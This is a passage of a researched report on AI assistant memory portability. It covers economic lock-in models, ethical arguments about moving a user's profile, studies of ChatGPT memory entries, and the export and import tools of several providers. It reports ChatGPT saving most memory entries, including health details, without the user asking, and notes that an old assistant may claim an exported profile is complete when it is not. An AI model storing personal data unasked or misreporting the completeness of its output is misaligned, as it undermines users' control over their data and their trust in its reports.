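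The zero-price result fits AI assistants better. Most people can use an assistant for free, and no company pays them to chat, so portability should help them. Subscribers might see fewer introductory offers. But companies can compete for free users with extras instead of cash, which complicates the result. Jeon and Menicucci (2023), in *Data portability and competition*, found that portability still strengthens competition after lock-in but reduces the benefits users receive before it, though in some cases users and companies both gain.

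### A model of memory itself

These models treat data as something a user hands over once. *Beyond Provenance* (Chen, Qin and Lin, 2026) instead models AI memory as something that goes out of date. A profile can be copied at no cost, but it loses part of its quality in each period. Restoring that quality takes new feedback from the user and engineering improvements from the platform.

Chen and colleagues conclude that portability gives more services access to good profiles now but leaves fewer good profiles in the long run. Each additional use of a profile exposes the person a little more to anyone who might exploit or imitate her, so she has less reason to keep it accurate. Changing who owns the profile does not solve the problem, because each side would put in the best amount of effort only if it received the full value of an improvement, and both cannot receive the full value at once.

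This argument applies better to a market where strangers buy access to profiles than to Marta's switch. In the equations, wider use brings the user a share of the revenue, possibly some compensation, and more exposure. The equations omit Marta's reason for moving her profile, which is to get better answers from a second assistant. Chen and colleagues tested their methods on a simulated economy, so how strongly real users react to exposure remains unknown.

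They also argue that no incumbent will offer portability voluntarily. The tools that Google and Anthropic released in March 2026 are consistent with this because they import profiles. A company gains from importing profiles whether or not its rivals do the same, while a good export tool mainly helps someone else.

### Does accumulated context feed on itself?

In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) describe a "context flywheel" in which each conversation or uploaded file improves an assistant's results, better results attract more users, and more users bring more data. They argue that as models become interchangeable, companies will compete through the context they hold, and users will stay because leaving means losing months or years of it.

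Their remedy is open protocols, shared technical rules that anyone can use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic developed, lets an AI application request data and actions from outside services. Moure and colleagues want assistants to also supply their own memory to other applications, with the user's permission. They consider this technically feasible but see little reason for companies to do it. In August 2025, when they wrote, OpenAI gave developers no way to read a user's ChatGPT memories, even with the user's consent. If the market does not change this, they want competition authorities to consider whether it is illegal for a company to force users onto its own memory system.

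The flywheel combines two separate effects. Marta's profile improves her own answers, which gives her a reason to stay. It helps new users only if the provider also learns from her data in some general way. A profile can therefore keep existing users without attracting others, and a company with a better product can still win anyone who has not yet built a profile.

Profiles also lose value as they age. In Chen and colleagues' model, if a person's preferences carry over from one month to the next with a factor of 0.95, the personal part of a profile that isn't updated keeps about 29% of its value after a year. An entry such as "vegetarian" will last longer than that, though "saving for course fees" may not. A second year of history therefore probably adds much less value than the first.

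Moure and colleagues supply some of the best evidence against their own position. Cursor, an AI code editor, went from nothing to more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue in 18 months while competing with established companies that had more user data. Open protocols for email and the web did not prevent Google from dominating email and browsers. MCP may have similar limits. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), MCP lowers switching costs between systems, but each provider still handles logins, model choice and the user interface partly in its own way.

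The main reply to the lock-in argument is that people will give up their context for a large enough improvement. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists chat history and personalisation among the barriers to leaving US providers, but concludes that such barriers "are not insurmountable" when the gap in price and performance is large. It also cites an estimate that moving usage to open models would be worth about $25 billion a year. Users are evidently forgoing large savings, though reliability and links to other software explain some of this, and nobody has measured how much is due to memory. In *We Need to Control Personal AI Data* (2025), Riley, who heads the Data Transfer Initiative, saw no significant lock-in as of August 2025, but expected switching without one's data to become less attractive as personalisation improved.

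Which side is right depends on how much a user would gain from a better model. Without a transfer, the rival must be worth over $5 a month more to Marta than her current assistant if she looks six months ahead, or $2.50 if she looks a year ahead. A programmer who uses an assistant all day could easily gain that much. Someone who wants recipes and cover letters may hardly notice the difference between two leading models, so the profile can determine whether she switches. Lock-in should therefore be strongest when rival models are close in quality.

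People may stay with a provider even when switching is easy. Giovannetti and Siciliani (2020), in *The Impact of Data Portability on Platform Competition*, report that fewer than 5% of customers changed their bank account even though a transfer took only seven days. Over the same decade, switching rose in insurance and energy, which had no data portability. They attribute the difference partly to the fact that insurance and energy contracts expire, which prompts customers to compare offers, while bank accounts continue. In their formal model, lower switching costs can even hurt a newcomer, because the incumbent competes harder when its customers can leave more easily. An assistant subscription that renews every month is like a bank account in this respect, though a much-discussed new model may prompt people to compare assistants, which rarely happens with banks.

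## Ethical arguments for and against letting a profile travel

Economic models add up gains and losses, but some claims about profiles concern what people are entitled to. Marta's sister could object to the transfer of her diagnosis even if every user gained from portability, and Marta could claim a right to her own profile even if portability never made assistants cheaper or better.

### The freedom to leave

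In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two things people can do when an organisation serves them badly. They can leave, which he called *exit*, or they can stay and complain, which he called *voice*. Applied to assistants, his distinction gives this argument:

1. A provider treats its users better when unhappy users can leave, or can complain with some effect.
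2. A user who would lose her profile by leaving is less likely to leave, so the provider can more safely ignore her complaints.
3. Therefore, providers will treat users better if profiles can travel.

Riley argues that free movement lets people choose services that meet their needs, which gives companies a reason to leave users in control. According to the Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026), people already choose assistants more for their makers' values than for performance, sometimes in quick reaction to the news. If so, users' ability to leave could push companies to behave better as well as to improve their answers.

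The first premise is only partly true. *Effective Voice* (2020), an article on online communities, points out that Hirschman thought some kinds of exit weaken voice while others strengthen it. If the users who care most about memory settings leave first, there may be nobody left to complain about those settings. But *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (2026) cites boycotts, which combine a complaint with a threat to leave, as a case where exit and voice strengthen each other.

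Voice can also work when exit is hard. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to its predecessor, GPT-4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the protest that followed and found that relatively few described moving to another service. Lai attributes this to people depending on ChatGPT for work or study and believing their companion existed only there. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, conclude from a formal model that voice is more likely in concentrated markets.

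But a protest like this needs many people with the same grievance, and nobody will organize one over "Prefers financial caution". If Marta's provider ignores her complaint, leaving may be her only remedy, and it helps her even if the company never notices. Helping individual users leave seems a safer reason for portability than disciplining providers, which works only if enough people are ready to switch.

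The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and Tech Policy Press' *Data Portability Can Restore Real Consumer Choice* also concludes that consent is not free if the user cannot leave without a penalty. Whether losing a profile counts as a penalty is debatable. Marta would be no worse off than before she signed up, but she would lose something she helped to make.

### A record that answers to the person it describes

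*Data Portability Revisited* argues that people, not providers, should control their data because it is bound up with their identity. Applied to profiles, the argument might be that Marta should control hers because it describes her values and shapes the advice she gets. On this view, she should be able to take it elsewhere, because she doesn't control it if a company alone decides where she can use it.

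The last step of this argument is weak, because Marta can control a record by reading, correcting and deleting it, none of which requires moving it. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* gives a better reason to let her have a copy. In one of its examples, a user contests a decision such as a refused loan, and the provider cites archived conversations that the user has no comparable record of. A copy would reduce that imbalance. If Marta can read her copy, another assistant can too, and the provider would need a good reason to stop her from giving it to one.

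### Continuity for people who rely on an assistant

Starting again with a new AI assistant is harder for some people than for others. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States who use or had used AI assistants. Seven welcomed an assistant that carried forward information about their disability or body, because they no longer had to repeat it. A blind participant said, "I don't want to keep reminding ChatGPT that I can't see." If repeating such facts is a burden, then sparing people that burden when they switch assistants is a reason to let the profile travel.

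This argument is convincing, but it applies to only part of a profile. Transferring a few facts these users stated themselves, such as their use of a screen reader or a wheelchair, would spare them most of the repetition. They would gain much less from transferring a guess about their character.

Users may also want to keep a companion, but portability offers continuity only to people who think that what they value is in the data. In Lai's sample, about 27% of posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described practical dependence on it. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," so moving the data to another model would not have preserved Rui for that user. By contrast, some users in an earlier study by Banks of the shutdown of Soulmate, a companion app, tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service (cited in Lai).

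### The Data Transfer Initiative's five principles

Riley turned the case for portability into five principles in August 2025, and the Data Transfer Initiative's *AI & Data Portability* repeats them almost word for word:

1. Users can download their personal data from an AI service and ask for its direct transfer to another, in a structured, machine-readable and well-documented format.
2. Portability covers personal data, including data used to customise the service. It does not cover training data, model weights or other parts of the service that are not specifically about the user.
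3. Portability tools follow an open technical specification, and services transfer data on a reciprocal basis, so a company that imports profiles must also export them.
4. AI services communicate through open protocols and do not impose unduly restrictive terms on their data interfaces.
5. In a direct transfer, each company vets the other's security, including its privacy policies, its openness towards users and its checks on who is asking.

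The second principle probably goes further than Article 20 of the GDPR. Riley's definition of personal data includes the assistant's responses, and a profile entry is data used for customisation no matter who wrote it. Even Marta's vector may qualify, since it relates specifically to her. However, the definition lists what the user provided, the responses she received, her activity data and data acquired from other sources. An inference that the system made and never showed her does not clearly fit any of these categories.

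The fifth principle addresses the risk of a careless or dishonest recipient. None of the five covers what a trustworthy recipient should do with a fact Marta shared for one purpose only, or what her sister might want. The organisation itself reported in March 2026 that companies were not yet meeting the principles, direct transfer was mostly unfinished, and safeguards for trust were missing.

### Information carries the rules of its setting

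The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity deals most directly with information shared for one purpose. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, holds that people's privacy is safe when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which they shared it, which doesn't require keeping it secret. A patient wants her doctor, and perhaps a specialist, to know about her illness, but not her employer. To judge a flow, one asks who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is, and on what terms it moves. These terms, such as confidentiality, are called the *transmission principle*. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* describes the theory as perhaps the dominant account of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science.

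The argument against letting a profile travel freely is that Marta shared each fact in a particular setting, and moving it out of that setting on different terms violates her privacy. A transfer also gives all the facts to a new recipient at once. Marta asked for the transfer, but Nissenbaum (2011) argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that consent is not a sufficient answer, because people cannot understand every relevant fact when they agree. Marta can hardly foresee every conversation in which the new assistant might use her fear of failing.

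In *Beyond Disclosure*, KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical case in which every step is lawful but someone is still harmed. A cancer survivor lives in a country whose law lets her keep a past diagnosis from insurers. She tells a chatbot, with memory switched on, that she is afraid the cancer will return. Later she asks it to help with an insurance questionnaire. Its draft never mentions cancer but refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. She submits it, and the insurer's software rates her as a higher risk.

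In that case, the information moves from one setting to another within a single assistant, which suggests that the change of provider is not the main problem. If Marta's new assistant uses "vegetarian" for recipes, as the old one did, only the company receiving the fact has changed. People differ in how much that matters to them. Six participants in Taheri and colleagues' study thought mainly of the assistant they were talking to, which would seem much the same after a switch. Three thought mainly of the company behind it and told it less than they would tell a person they trusted.

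A transfer can still make matters worse if it strips out the conversations, because the new provider then receives "regular hospital follow-ups" with no sign that the user said it in confidence while talking about her fears. KC and colleagues want systems to store such limits with the information and enforce them, instead of retrieving whatever seems relevant to the question. If they are right, a transfer has to include those limits.

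*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) objects that contextual integrity cannot explain violations that arise when a system infers facts from data, and that it gives no grounds for condemning a harmful practice once everyone is used to it. The second objection matters here because the norms for talking to an assistant are only a few years old, and the companies' own products are helping to form them. The theory is more useful for asking where a fact came from than for deciding what the rules should be.

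### Passing moods and fresh starts

Suppose that during three bad weeks in spring, Marta wrote about her fear of failing. The profile entry "Afraid of failing at a career change" was true then. If the entry moves without its date or the chats behind it, the new assistant may treat the fear as a lasting trait and still be reassuring her two years later, when she wants a frank opinion.

Assistants make this kind of mistake even without a transfer. A participant in Taheri and colleagues' study told an assistant that caregivers prepare things in the morning. After that, whenever it suggested a glass of water before bed, it added that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. The participant gave up correcting it. Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, describe an imaginary user who often goes to the pub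 after long meetings. An assistant that learns the habit might reserve a table on every busy day, although the user is trying to drink less. Both cases are objections to memory in general. Moving the profile spreads the error to a second company, but it also gives the user a chance to read and remove the entry.

A fresh start has value because even an accurate record can hold someone back. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* argues that human relationships depend on both sides forgetting, because people find it easier to forgive each other and to change as old embarrassments fade. The paper cites Mayer-Schönberger's observation that forgetting was slightly easier and cheaper than remembering for most of history, and that computers have reversed this. People who change assistants now get a fresh start without asking for one, which they would lose if profiles always travelled.

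This is a good argument against automatic transfer, but a weak one against transfer on request, since Marta can choose not to ask. It would be stronger if people with power over her could expect her to provide a profile. A new employer might want her to bring her old profile to its own assistant, just as employers now ask for references, and refusing might look suspicious. A ban on export would prevent this, but it would also stop everyone who wants to take their profile with them. A rule against demanding profiles would be better targeted. A fresh start also requires the old provider to delete her profile.

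### The sister and the provider

Marta's sister has the simplest objection to the transfer. She told Marta about her diabetes but never agreed to let one company store that information, and the transfer would give it to a second company. Frazier and Joseph raise the same worry about an employer's secrets, which could leave with an employee's profile. Marta works in a bank, so her chats may well contain such secrets.

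Some entries about other people may travel. People tell friends about a relative's illness when they plan a dinner, and few relatives would mind. Contextual integrity therefore allows the new assistant to use the diabetes entry to plan dinners, as the Working Party's guidelines do. But the sister cannot check what the assistant does with the entry, and Marta has little reason to check for her. That favours leaving such entries behind unless Marta selects them. Marta has no authority to share the bank's information, which favours leaving it behind altogether.

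The provider objects that a company is entitled to the product of its own work. It built the system that inferred "Prefers financial caution" from two years of chats, so it need not give that inference to a competitor. Frazier and Joseph expect companies to argue that such insights are proprietary.

The claim is much stronger for the method than for the result. A competitor that reads "Prefers financial caution" learns something about Marta and almost nothing about how the system works. Marta also supplied all the material for that sentence. An accountant who works out a client's tax can keep his spreadsheet formulas, but it would be odd for him to forbid the client to tell her next accountant the figure. The vector is a harder case because of trade secrets, but a competitor could not use it anyway.

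### Can a list of preferences stand for someone's values?

Both sides have so far assumed that a profile contains something worth moving or protecting. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give reasons to doubt that preferences can represent values in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They call preference a "thin" concept because it is a ranking of options that leaves out the reasons for it, unlike "thick" concepts such as health or beauty, which both describe and evaluate.

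They suggest modelling a decision in three steps. A person first evaluates the options separately by each value that matters to her. She then weighs these evaluations against each other, as far as she can, in a way that depends on the situation. Finally, she chooses. Her preferences are formed in the second step, so they can change with the situation even when her values stay the same. A system that has stored only her preferences cannot reliably work out what she would want in a different situation.

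This criticism applies less to an entry like "vegetarian." Marta may avoid meat because of animal suffering, her religion, her cholesterol or the cost. The reason hardly matters for recipes, so a new assistant can safely use the entry to suggest them. But it does matter if she asks about leather shoes or a pension fund that invests in meat companies. If she only wants to lower her cholesterol, an assistant that assumed she was concerned about animals would be inventing a value for her.

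The entry "Prefers financial caution" does much worse. Marta put safety above growth for her course fees because she will need that money soon. At 41, she won't need her pension for decades, so there she may put growth first. In deciding whether to retrain, she has to weigh a secure income against work she might find more worthwhile, and she may not have decided how the two compare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people sometimes cannot rank such options. The entry would then push the assistant's advice towards an answer she has not reached.

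Even an accurate entry may serve Marta badly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who argued that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. Someone who has been poor for a long time may stop wanting what she could never afford. Such *adaptive preferences*, as philosophers call them, are a standard objection to the view that a person is well off when she gets what she wants. If Marta's caution comes from years in which any loss would have been a disaster, an assistant that keeps acting on it could hold her to limits that no longer exist, and moving the profile would carry those limits into a new service.

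It would be just as bad for the assistant to treat her caution as a symptom and overrule it. Many people are cautious because they have thought about risk and dislike it. Nothing in the entry distinguishes them from people who have just got used to having no choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how to separate legitimate from illegitimate changes in what people value.

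They propose aligning an assistant with the ideal of a good assistant instead of with its user's preferences. A good assistant does not apply a preference from one context to another without good reason. It leaves room for the user's values to change, and when a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without claiming to know which is best. It still has to learn her preferences, but it treats them as evidence. On this view, a profile may travel, provided the new assistant also treats it as evidence. The profile is more useful if it includes the reasons behind the preferences. "Saving for course fees until 2027" is nearly as short as "Prefers financial caution" and much harder to misapply.

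### Three intermediate positions

Few of these objections apply to the whole profile, so it makes sense to consider moving only part of it. A provider could move only what the user has stated, let her choose which categories to move, or move inferences only after she has reviewed them.

| Objection | Only stated data | By category | Inferences after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information leaves its setting | Not met | Mostly met, if categories match settings | Met where the user spots the problem |
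| A mood becomes a trait | Mostly met | Not met | Met, if she reads carefully |
| No fresh start | Partly met | Met for categories she leaves behind | Met for inferences only |
| Other people's interests | Not met | Partly met | Not met |
| The provider's claim to its inferences | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Preferences are not values | Partly met | Partly met | Mostly met, if she can add reasons |

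Moving only stated data is the simplest rule, and providers would find it the easiest to accept. A stated entry such as "Vegetarian" would move, but an inference such as "Prefers financial caution" would not. But the rule would also move the sister's diabetes, because Marta stated it, and the cancer survivor's fears. If old chats count as stated data, the rule protects less than it seems to, because the new assistant could draw the same inferences from them.

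Choosing what to transfer by category comes closest to what contextual integrity requires. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) cites a study by Jamieson and Yamashita, who had people compare two systems for moving social media profiles and concluded that portability must be context-specific to empower users. But categories are hard to separate, since "vegetarian" could belong under food, health or religion. One of Taheri and colleagues' participants kept a separate diet persona in Gemini, but its rules still appeared when the participant asked about dinner with a friend. The same participant rejected a memory switch for each message because nobody can say in advance when a fact will be relevant. Broad categories such as work and health avoid some of these problems but transfer more information.

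Review is the only one of the three that can correct an inference before it moves to another assistant. It supports the idea that Marta should have authority over the record, and it lets her replace "Prefers financial caution" with the sentence about course fees. But review takes time. Frazier and Joseph warn that checking one's digital memory could become a new kind of personal paperwork, and people who face too many such requests tend to accept everything, as they do with cookies. One review when she switches assistants should be more bearable than a question after every message. However, Marta may approve an adaptive preference without hesitation because she is used to it, and she cannot consent for her sister.

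The rules work better together. Marta could transfer the entries she stated herself by category, with entries about other people excluded by default, and approve each inference separately. "Vegetarian" would transfer under food, with a note that it is for recipes. "Prefers financial caution" would not transfer unless she approved or rewrote it. The provider would still object to exporting its inferences, but this is the weakest of the objections when the inference is a plain sentence about the user.

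## Studies of deployed assistants: what they record, show and export

Marta can only approve the inferences about her before a transfer if she can see them, and her approval only matters if the tool moves what she approved. Neither is certain with today's assistants. In the largest set of real memory entries that researchers have described, ChatGPT saved nearly all the entries without a detected request from the user. The memory list it shows users covers only part of what it can draw on, and the memory imports of March 2026 work by having the old assistant write a new description of the user.

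### 2,050 entries from ChatGPT

Dash and colleagues obtained ChatGPT memory entries from users they recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies. Each participant had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Participants requested a copy of their data under the GDPR's right of access and donated it. Of the 80 people in the analysis, 65 had memory entries.

The researchers rebuilt these entries from the conversation files, where the `bio` tool left a confirmation whenever ChatGPT saved something. They traced each confirmation back to the text ChatGPT had sent to the tool and to the user's message just before it. This gave them 2,050 entries from 1,058 conversations. Because they counted entries at the moment ChatGPT wrote them, the total may include some that users later deleted.

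To find out whether a user had asked for each entry, the researchers searched the users' messages for expressions such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "add to memory". Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message containing one. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT saved the other 96% without being asked.

A keyword search misses some requests. For example, "From now on, answer in bullet points" contains none of the published examples of trigger words, though the user clearly wants ChatGPT to keep the instruction. But even if the search missed four out of every five requests, ChatGPT would still have saved about 80% of the entries without being asked. It displayed a small "memory updated" notice when it saved something, so these saves weren't secret.

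GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then labelled the entries using the GDPR's definitions. It labelled 28% of them as containing personal data and 7% as containing *special-category data*. This category covers sensitive matters such as health, religion and ethnic origin, which the GDPR protects more strictly. Health was the most common kind, and 35% of participants had at least one entry about it. According to its documentation, OpenAI had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asked.

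These labels are the weakest part of the study. Two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with the model only 74% of the time. If those 100 entries resembled the rest, someone who answered "no" every time would have matched the model more often than the researchers did, because it rarely found either kind of data. The 28% also seems too low under the GDPR, which counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data. Nearly every entry linked to a user's account should therefore qualify, including "vegetarian".

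The model also labeled 52% of entries as containing psychological content, and its labels for this category matched the researchers' 93% of the time. The figure overstates how much of the content was intimate, because nearly three quarters of these entries recorded a "desire". That category includes ordinary preferences and goals, so it could cover a wish for short answers. Emotions appeared in about 7% of all entries, and some of those were intimate. One recorded that a user had felt lonely at times despite having friends and family.

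Dash and colleagues read this as a sign that ChatGPT mostly stores lasting characteristics and few passing states. That would weaken the worry that a profile turns moods into traits. But they sorted entries by type without measuring how long each one stayed true. Marta's "Prefers financial caution" entry would count as a lasting desire, although it was about one year's course fees.

The participants were mostly men, nearly all from the United States and Europe, and they used ChatGPT heavily, so the percentages may not hold for other users. The study also could not cover chat-history reference, which leaves no message from the `bio` tool. This gap has grown since the participants donated their data, because a background process has replaced the list of saved memories. OpenAI now calls that list "legacy", though some users can switch back to it. The new process probably saves at least as much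 without users asking.

### How closely the entries follow what users said

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories are "directly grounded" in what users said. That figure is the average share of an entry's words that also appear in the user's full history, not the share of entries that are accurate. When the researchers compared each entry only with the message that triggered it, the average was 47%.

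Part of that increase is unavoidable, since a longer text contains more distinct words. "Prefers financial caution" could score 100% if Marta had used those three words in three unrelated chats. The full history also included earlier memory entries, so one mistaken entry could make the next one look well grounded.

A second test is more informative. GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the conversation.

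| Judgement, using the full history | Share of entries |
| --- | --- |
| The user stated it, or the entry paraphrases the user | 77% |
| It follows logically from what the user said | 14% |
| Weak support | 5% |
| No support, or contradicted | 4% |

Two researchers checked a sample of 50 and agreed with the judge model about 94% of the time. They also found that some low scores were undeserved. In one case, a user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT saved the user's name. The judge model rated the entry as unsupported because it did not have the file. Other low scores seem deserved. When a user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been choosing music for someone else.

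The 65 people with entries had about 32 each on average. If the judge is right, about seven of those were inferences or had even less support. Most people could check seven sentences in a few minutes, so reviewing inferences before a transfer looks practical. But ChatGPT did not mark the inferences, so a user would have to read the whole list to find them. The legal treatment of inferred entries also depends on this missing label.

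### What users can see and delete

For *Privacy Control in Conversational LLM Platforms* (2026), Li, Wu and colleagues tested the privacy controls of Character.ai, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI and Pi between November 2024 and January 2025. They entered similar messages into each, such as an introduction by an invented researcher called Johnny, and tried every setting they could find. They repeated this signed out, with a free account and, where available, with a paid account. They did not observe ordinary users, so the study shows which controls existed but not whether people found or understood them.

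At the time, only ChatGPT and Gemini derived memories from conversations. Users of both could read, correct and delete these memories, but only after the assistant had saved them. ChatGPT users could open a temporary chat, which saved nothing, but they had to do so before they wrote. Opting out of model training did not stop the assistant from remembering users' data.

Li and colleagues call the effects of deletion "local" because deleting a chat left the memories from it in place, and deleting a memory left the chat in place. Most of the screens they describe will have changed since, but this problem remains. OpenAI now tells users who want to remove a fact to delete both the saved memory and the chat in which they first mentioned it, and then to check the memory summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. The "Don't mention this again" button only makes ChatGPT less likely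 to bring the fact up.

The import prompts also cover what the old assistant has learned from past conversations. If Marta deletes the saved memory about her fear of failing but keeps the chats about retraining, ChatGPT can still mention that fear in its reply to the prompt.

Li and colleagues also compared the companies' terms. All six let users own what they type, and all except Pi's let them own what the model writes. A memory entry is text that a model wrote about the user. If "output" in these terms includes memory entries, any of those five companies would contradict its own contract by refusing to export them on the grounds that it owns them. But the companies probably had essays and pictures in mind when they wrote the terms.

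Joshi (2025), in *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, tried a simpler test on her own account. She asked ChatGPT what it knew about her personal life from all their past interactions and compared the reply with her saved memories. The two did not fully match, and she suspects that ChatGPT's ability to reference past chats explains the difference. One person's test shows that such a mismatch can occur, but not how large it usually is.

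Joshi also found that ChatGPT does not always follow a preference it has saved. She repeatedly told it to ask her questions one at a time. Her saved memories contained several versions of this instruction, but ChatGPT still did not follow it reliably. If she moved the instruction to another assistant, it would arrive intact, but she could not tell from ChatGPT's behaviour whether it had ever had much effect.

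### The export and import tools

The table compares the companies' tools as they stood in early December 2026.

| Tool | What moves | What is lost | How long it takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude memory import | A description of the user by the old assistant | Chats and files, and perhaps facts unrelated to work | Entries appear shortly after pasting |
| Claude memory export | The text of Claude's memory | The chats behind it | As long as copying takes |
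| Gemini memory import | A description of the user by the old assistant | Chats and files | Gemini processes it at once |
| Gemini chat import | A ZIP file of old chats, up to 5 GB | Images and attachments | Up to a day |
| ChatGPT export | Chats and other account data | Chats the user has deleted | Up to seven days |
| Meta AI export | A copy of the user's Meta AI data | No documented way to load it into a rival | Not stated |

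To import memory into Claude, a user copies a prompt into her old assistant and pastes the reply into Claude's settings. According to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, the prompt requests instructions, personal details, projects, tools, preferences and anything else the old assistant has stored, with dates if available. Claude extracts "key information" from the reply and saves it as separate entries, which the user can review. A few organisations still have an older version of memory, where this step can take 24 hours.

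Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* promises an import "in under a minute", after which the first conversation will feel like the hundredth. On its help page, however, Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not always incorporate what the user pastes. Claude's memory focuses on work, according to the same page, and may not retain unrelated personal details. Marta would have to check her new entries after the import to find out whether Claude had kept "vegetarian".

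Claude's users can export their memory by copying the stored text from the settings. Anthropic also suggests asking Claude to write out its memories "verbatim", which is more convenient but depends on the model copying correctly. Claude's general data export is a separate ZIP file. MemoryPlugin's *How to Copy an Entire Claude Conversation (and Use It Later)* reports that it contains every conversation but none of the memory entries. MemoryPlugin sells a product for storing Claude chats, so it has an interest in pointing out what the official export lacks.

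Sources differ on when Claude's import began. VPNCentral's *Claude Memory Import Revolutionizes AI Switching* gives 3 March 2026, but Willison (2026) quoted the prompt from Anthropic's dedicated import page on 1 March, so the page was online by then, a day before free users got memory. According to The Decoder, Anthropic released it while users were already looking to leave OpenAI over a military contract that Anthropic had turned down. Tom's Guide's *Claude Memory just launched and it syncs with ChatGPT* had already explained a more laborious way to bring over ChatGPT memories when Claude's memory first appeared in 2025.

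Google's memory import for Gemini copies Anthropic's method. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) announced it on 26 March, along with an import tool for whole chat histories. Sources with later dates describe the same tools. Google's regional blog for the Arab world reported them on 27 March, MediaPost's *Google Lets Users 'Import Memories' Into Gemini* (2026) reported them as new on 2 September, and Google's *How to transfer your chat history into Gemini* (2026) was a reminder published on 19 November.

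The chat import moves far more than a description does. A user can upload five ZIP files a day and continue old conversations in Gemini, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. Particle.news' *Google Rolls Out Gemini Tools To Import AI Memories and Chat History* reports that only the text is transferred. The user can later delete single chats or a whole import. If she uploads a newer export, Gemini adds the new conversations and overwrites those imported earlier, but she has to wait for a new export each time she wants to update Gemini.

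Neither of Google's tools is available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. If Marta lives in the EU, she has a legal right to take her chats out of ChatGPT but cannot load them into Gemini with Google's tool. Users elsewhere can use the tool but often have no such right. The tools also exclude work and school accounts and anyone under 18.

OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes the export as a ZIP file with the user's conversations, other account data and a viewer for searching them. The download link from the settings page expires after 24 hours. People on a company's Business or Enterprise plan cannot export their own data and have to ask the workspace's owner.

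OpenAI does not list saved memories among the contents of its data export, but Dash and colleagues found them in the exported conversation files, in messages to the `bio` tool. A determined user or a new provider could therefore recover at least the older entries. Entries that the new background process writes may not appear in the conversations.

OpenAI documents no tool for importing a rival's profile. *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace* describes the closest alternative, which is to upload an exported chat file to a new conversation. ChatGPT can consult the file only in that conversation. Users can also paste in a description and ask ChatGPT to remember it, but they have to work out how to do this themselves. Because OpenAI doesn't import profiles, it avoids the Data Transfer Initiative's reciprocity condition, though its users might like to bring a profile back.

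**Meta AI.** Meta lets users download their information from its AI app, website and glasses in formats readable by people and programs. The only import it documents moves a user's data from an older version of the Meta AI website to the current one. Meta AI also personalises its answers using the user's age, gender and interests, which Meta takes partly from activity on its other products. A former Facebook user's AI profile may therefore depend on years of likes that she never thought of as part of a conversation.

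The companies also differ in what they may do with imported data. Google saves imported chats in the user's activity record and uses them to improve its services, which includes training AI models. Importing memories also creates a chat, so Google probably treats the imported description the same way. OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts unless the user turns off a setting. Meta uses people's interactions with its AI to improve that AI. Anthropic's import instructions do not mention training, so users have to check the company's general privacy terms.

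A transfer can therefore turn old conversations into training data for a second company. Marta may have opted out of training at OpenAI, but the ZIP file does not include that choice. She would have to find the equivalent setting at the new provider before uploading anything, because deleting an imported chat later may not undo training that has already used it.

### A new description in place of the stored record

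Willison commented that Anthropic's import feature "is a prompt", and Google's memory import is one too. This is practical because the old provider doesn't have to build or agree to anything. But the old assistant's reply is a new text about the user, which may differ from the record the provider has stored.

When Marta pastes the prompt into ChatGPT, the software around the model adds some of her stored profile to the input, and the model replies from that. If her profile is a short list of saved memories, the whole list may fit, and a current model should copy it fairly well. If her profile rests on two years of chats, the system has to search for passages to give the model, and a request for everything provides very little basis for choosing them. Even when told not to omit anything, the model can't include passages it never received.

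Anthropic's prompt ends with an instruction for the old assistant to confirm whether the list is complete. A model given only 40 of the 60 entries that the provider stores may still answer that the list is complete, because it can't detect the other 20 unless the software indicates that they exist or gives it access to the stored entries.

The reply also depends on the mode and prompt wording the user chooses. Shanklin (2026), in *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*, notes that ChatGPT writes a fuller summary in its Thinking mode. A stored record would be the same length in any mode. Tom's Guide's *You can move your ChatGPT memory to Claude in 60 seconds* prints a different version of Anthropic's prompt, which covers only projects the user "meaningfully built or committed to". Marta is still thinking about becoming a teacher, so an assistant following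 that version might leave her plans out. The version on Anthropic's help page covers goals and recurring topics, so the reply would probably include her plans.

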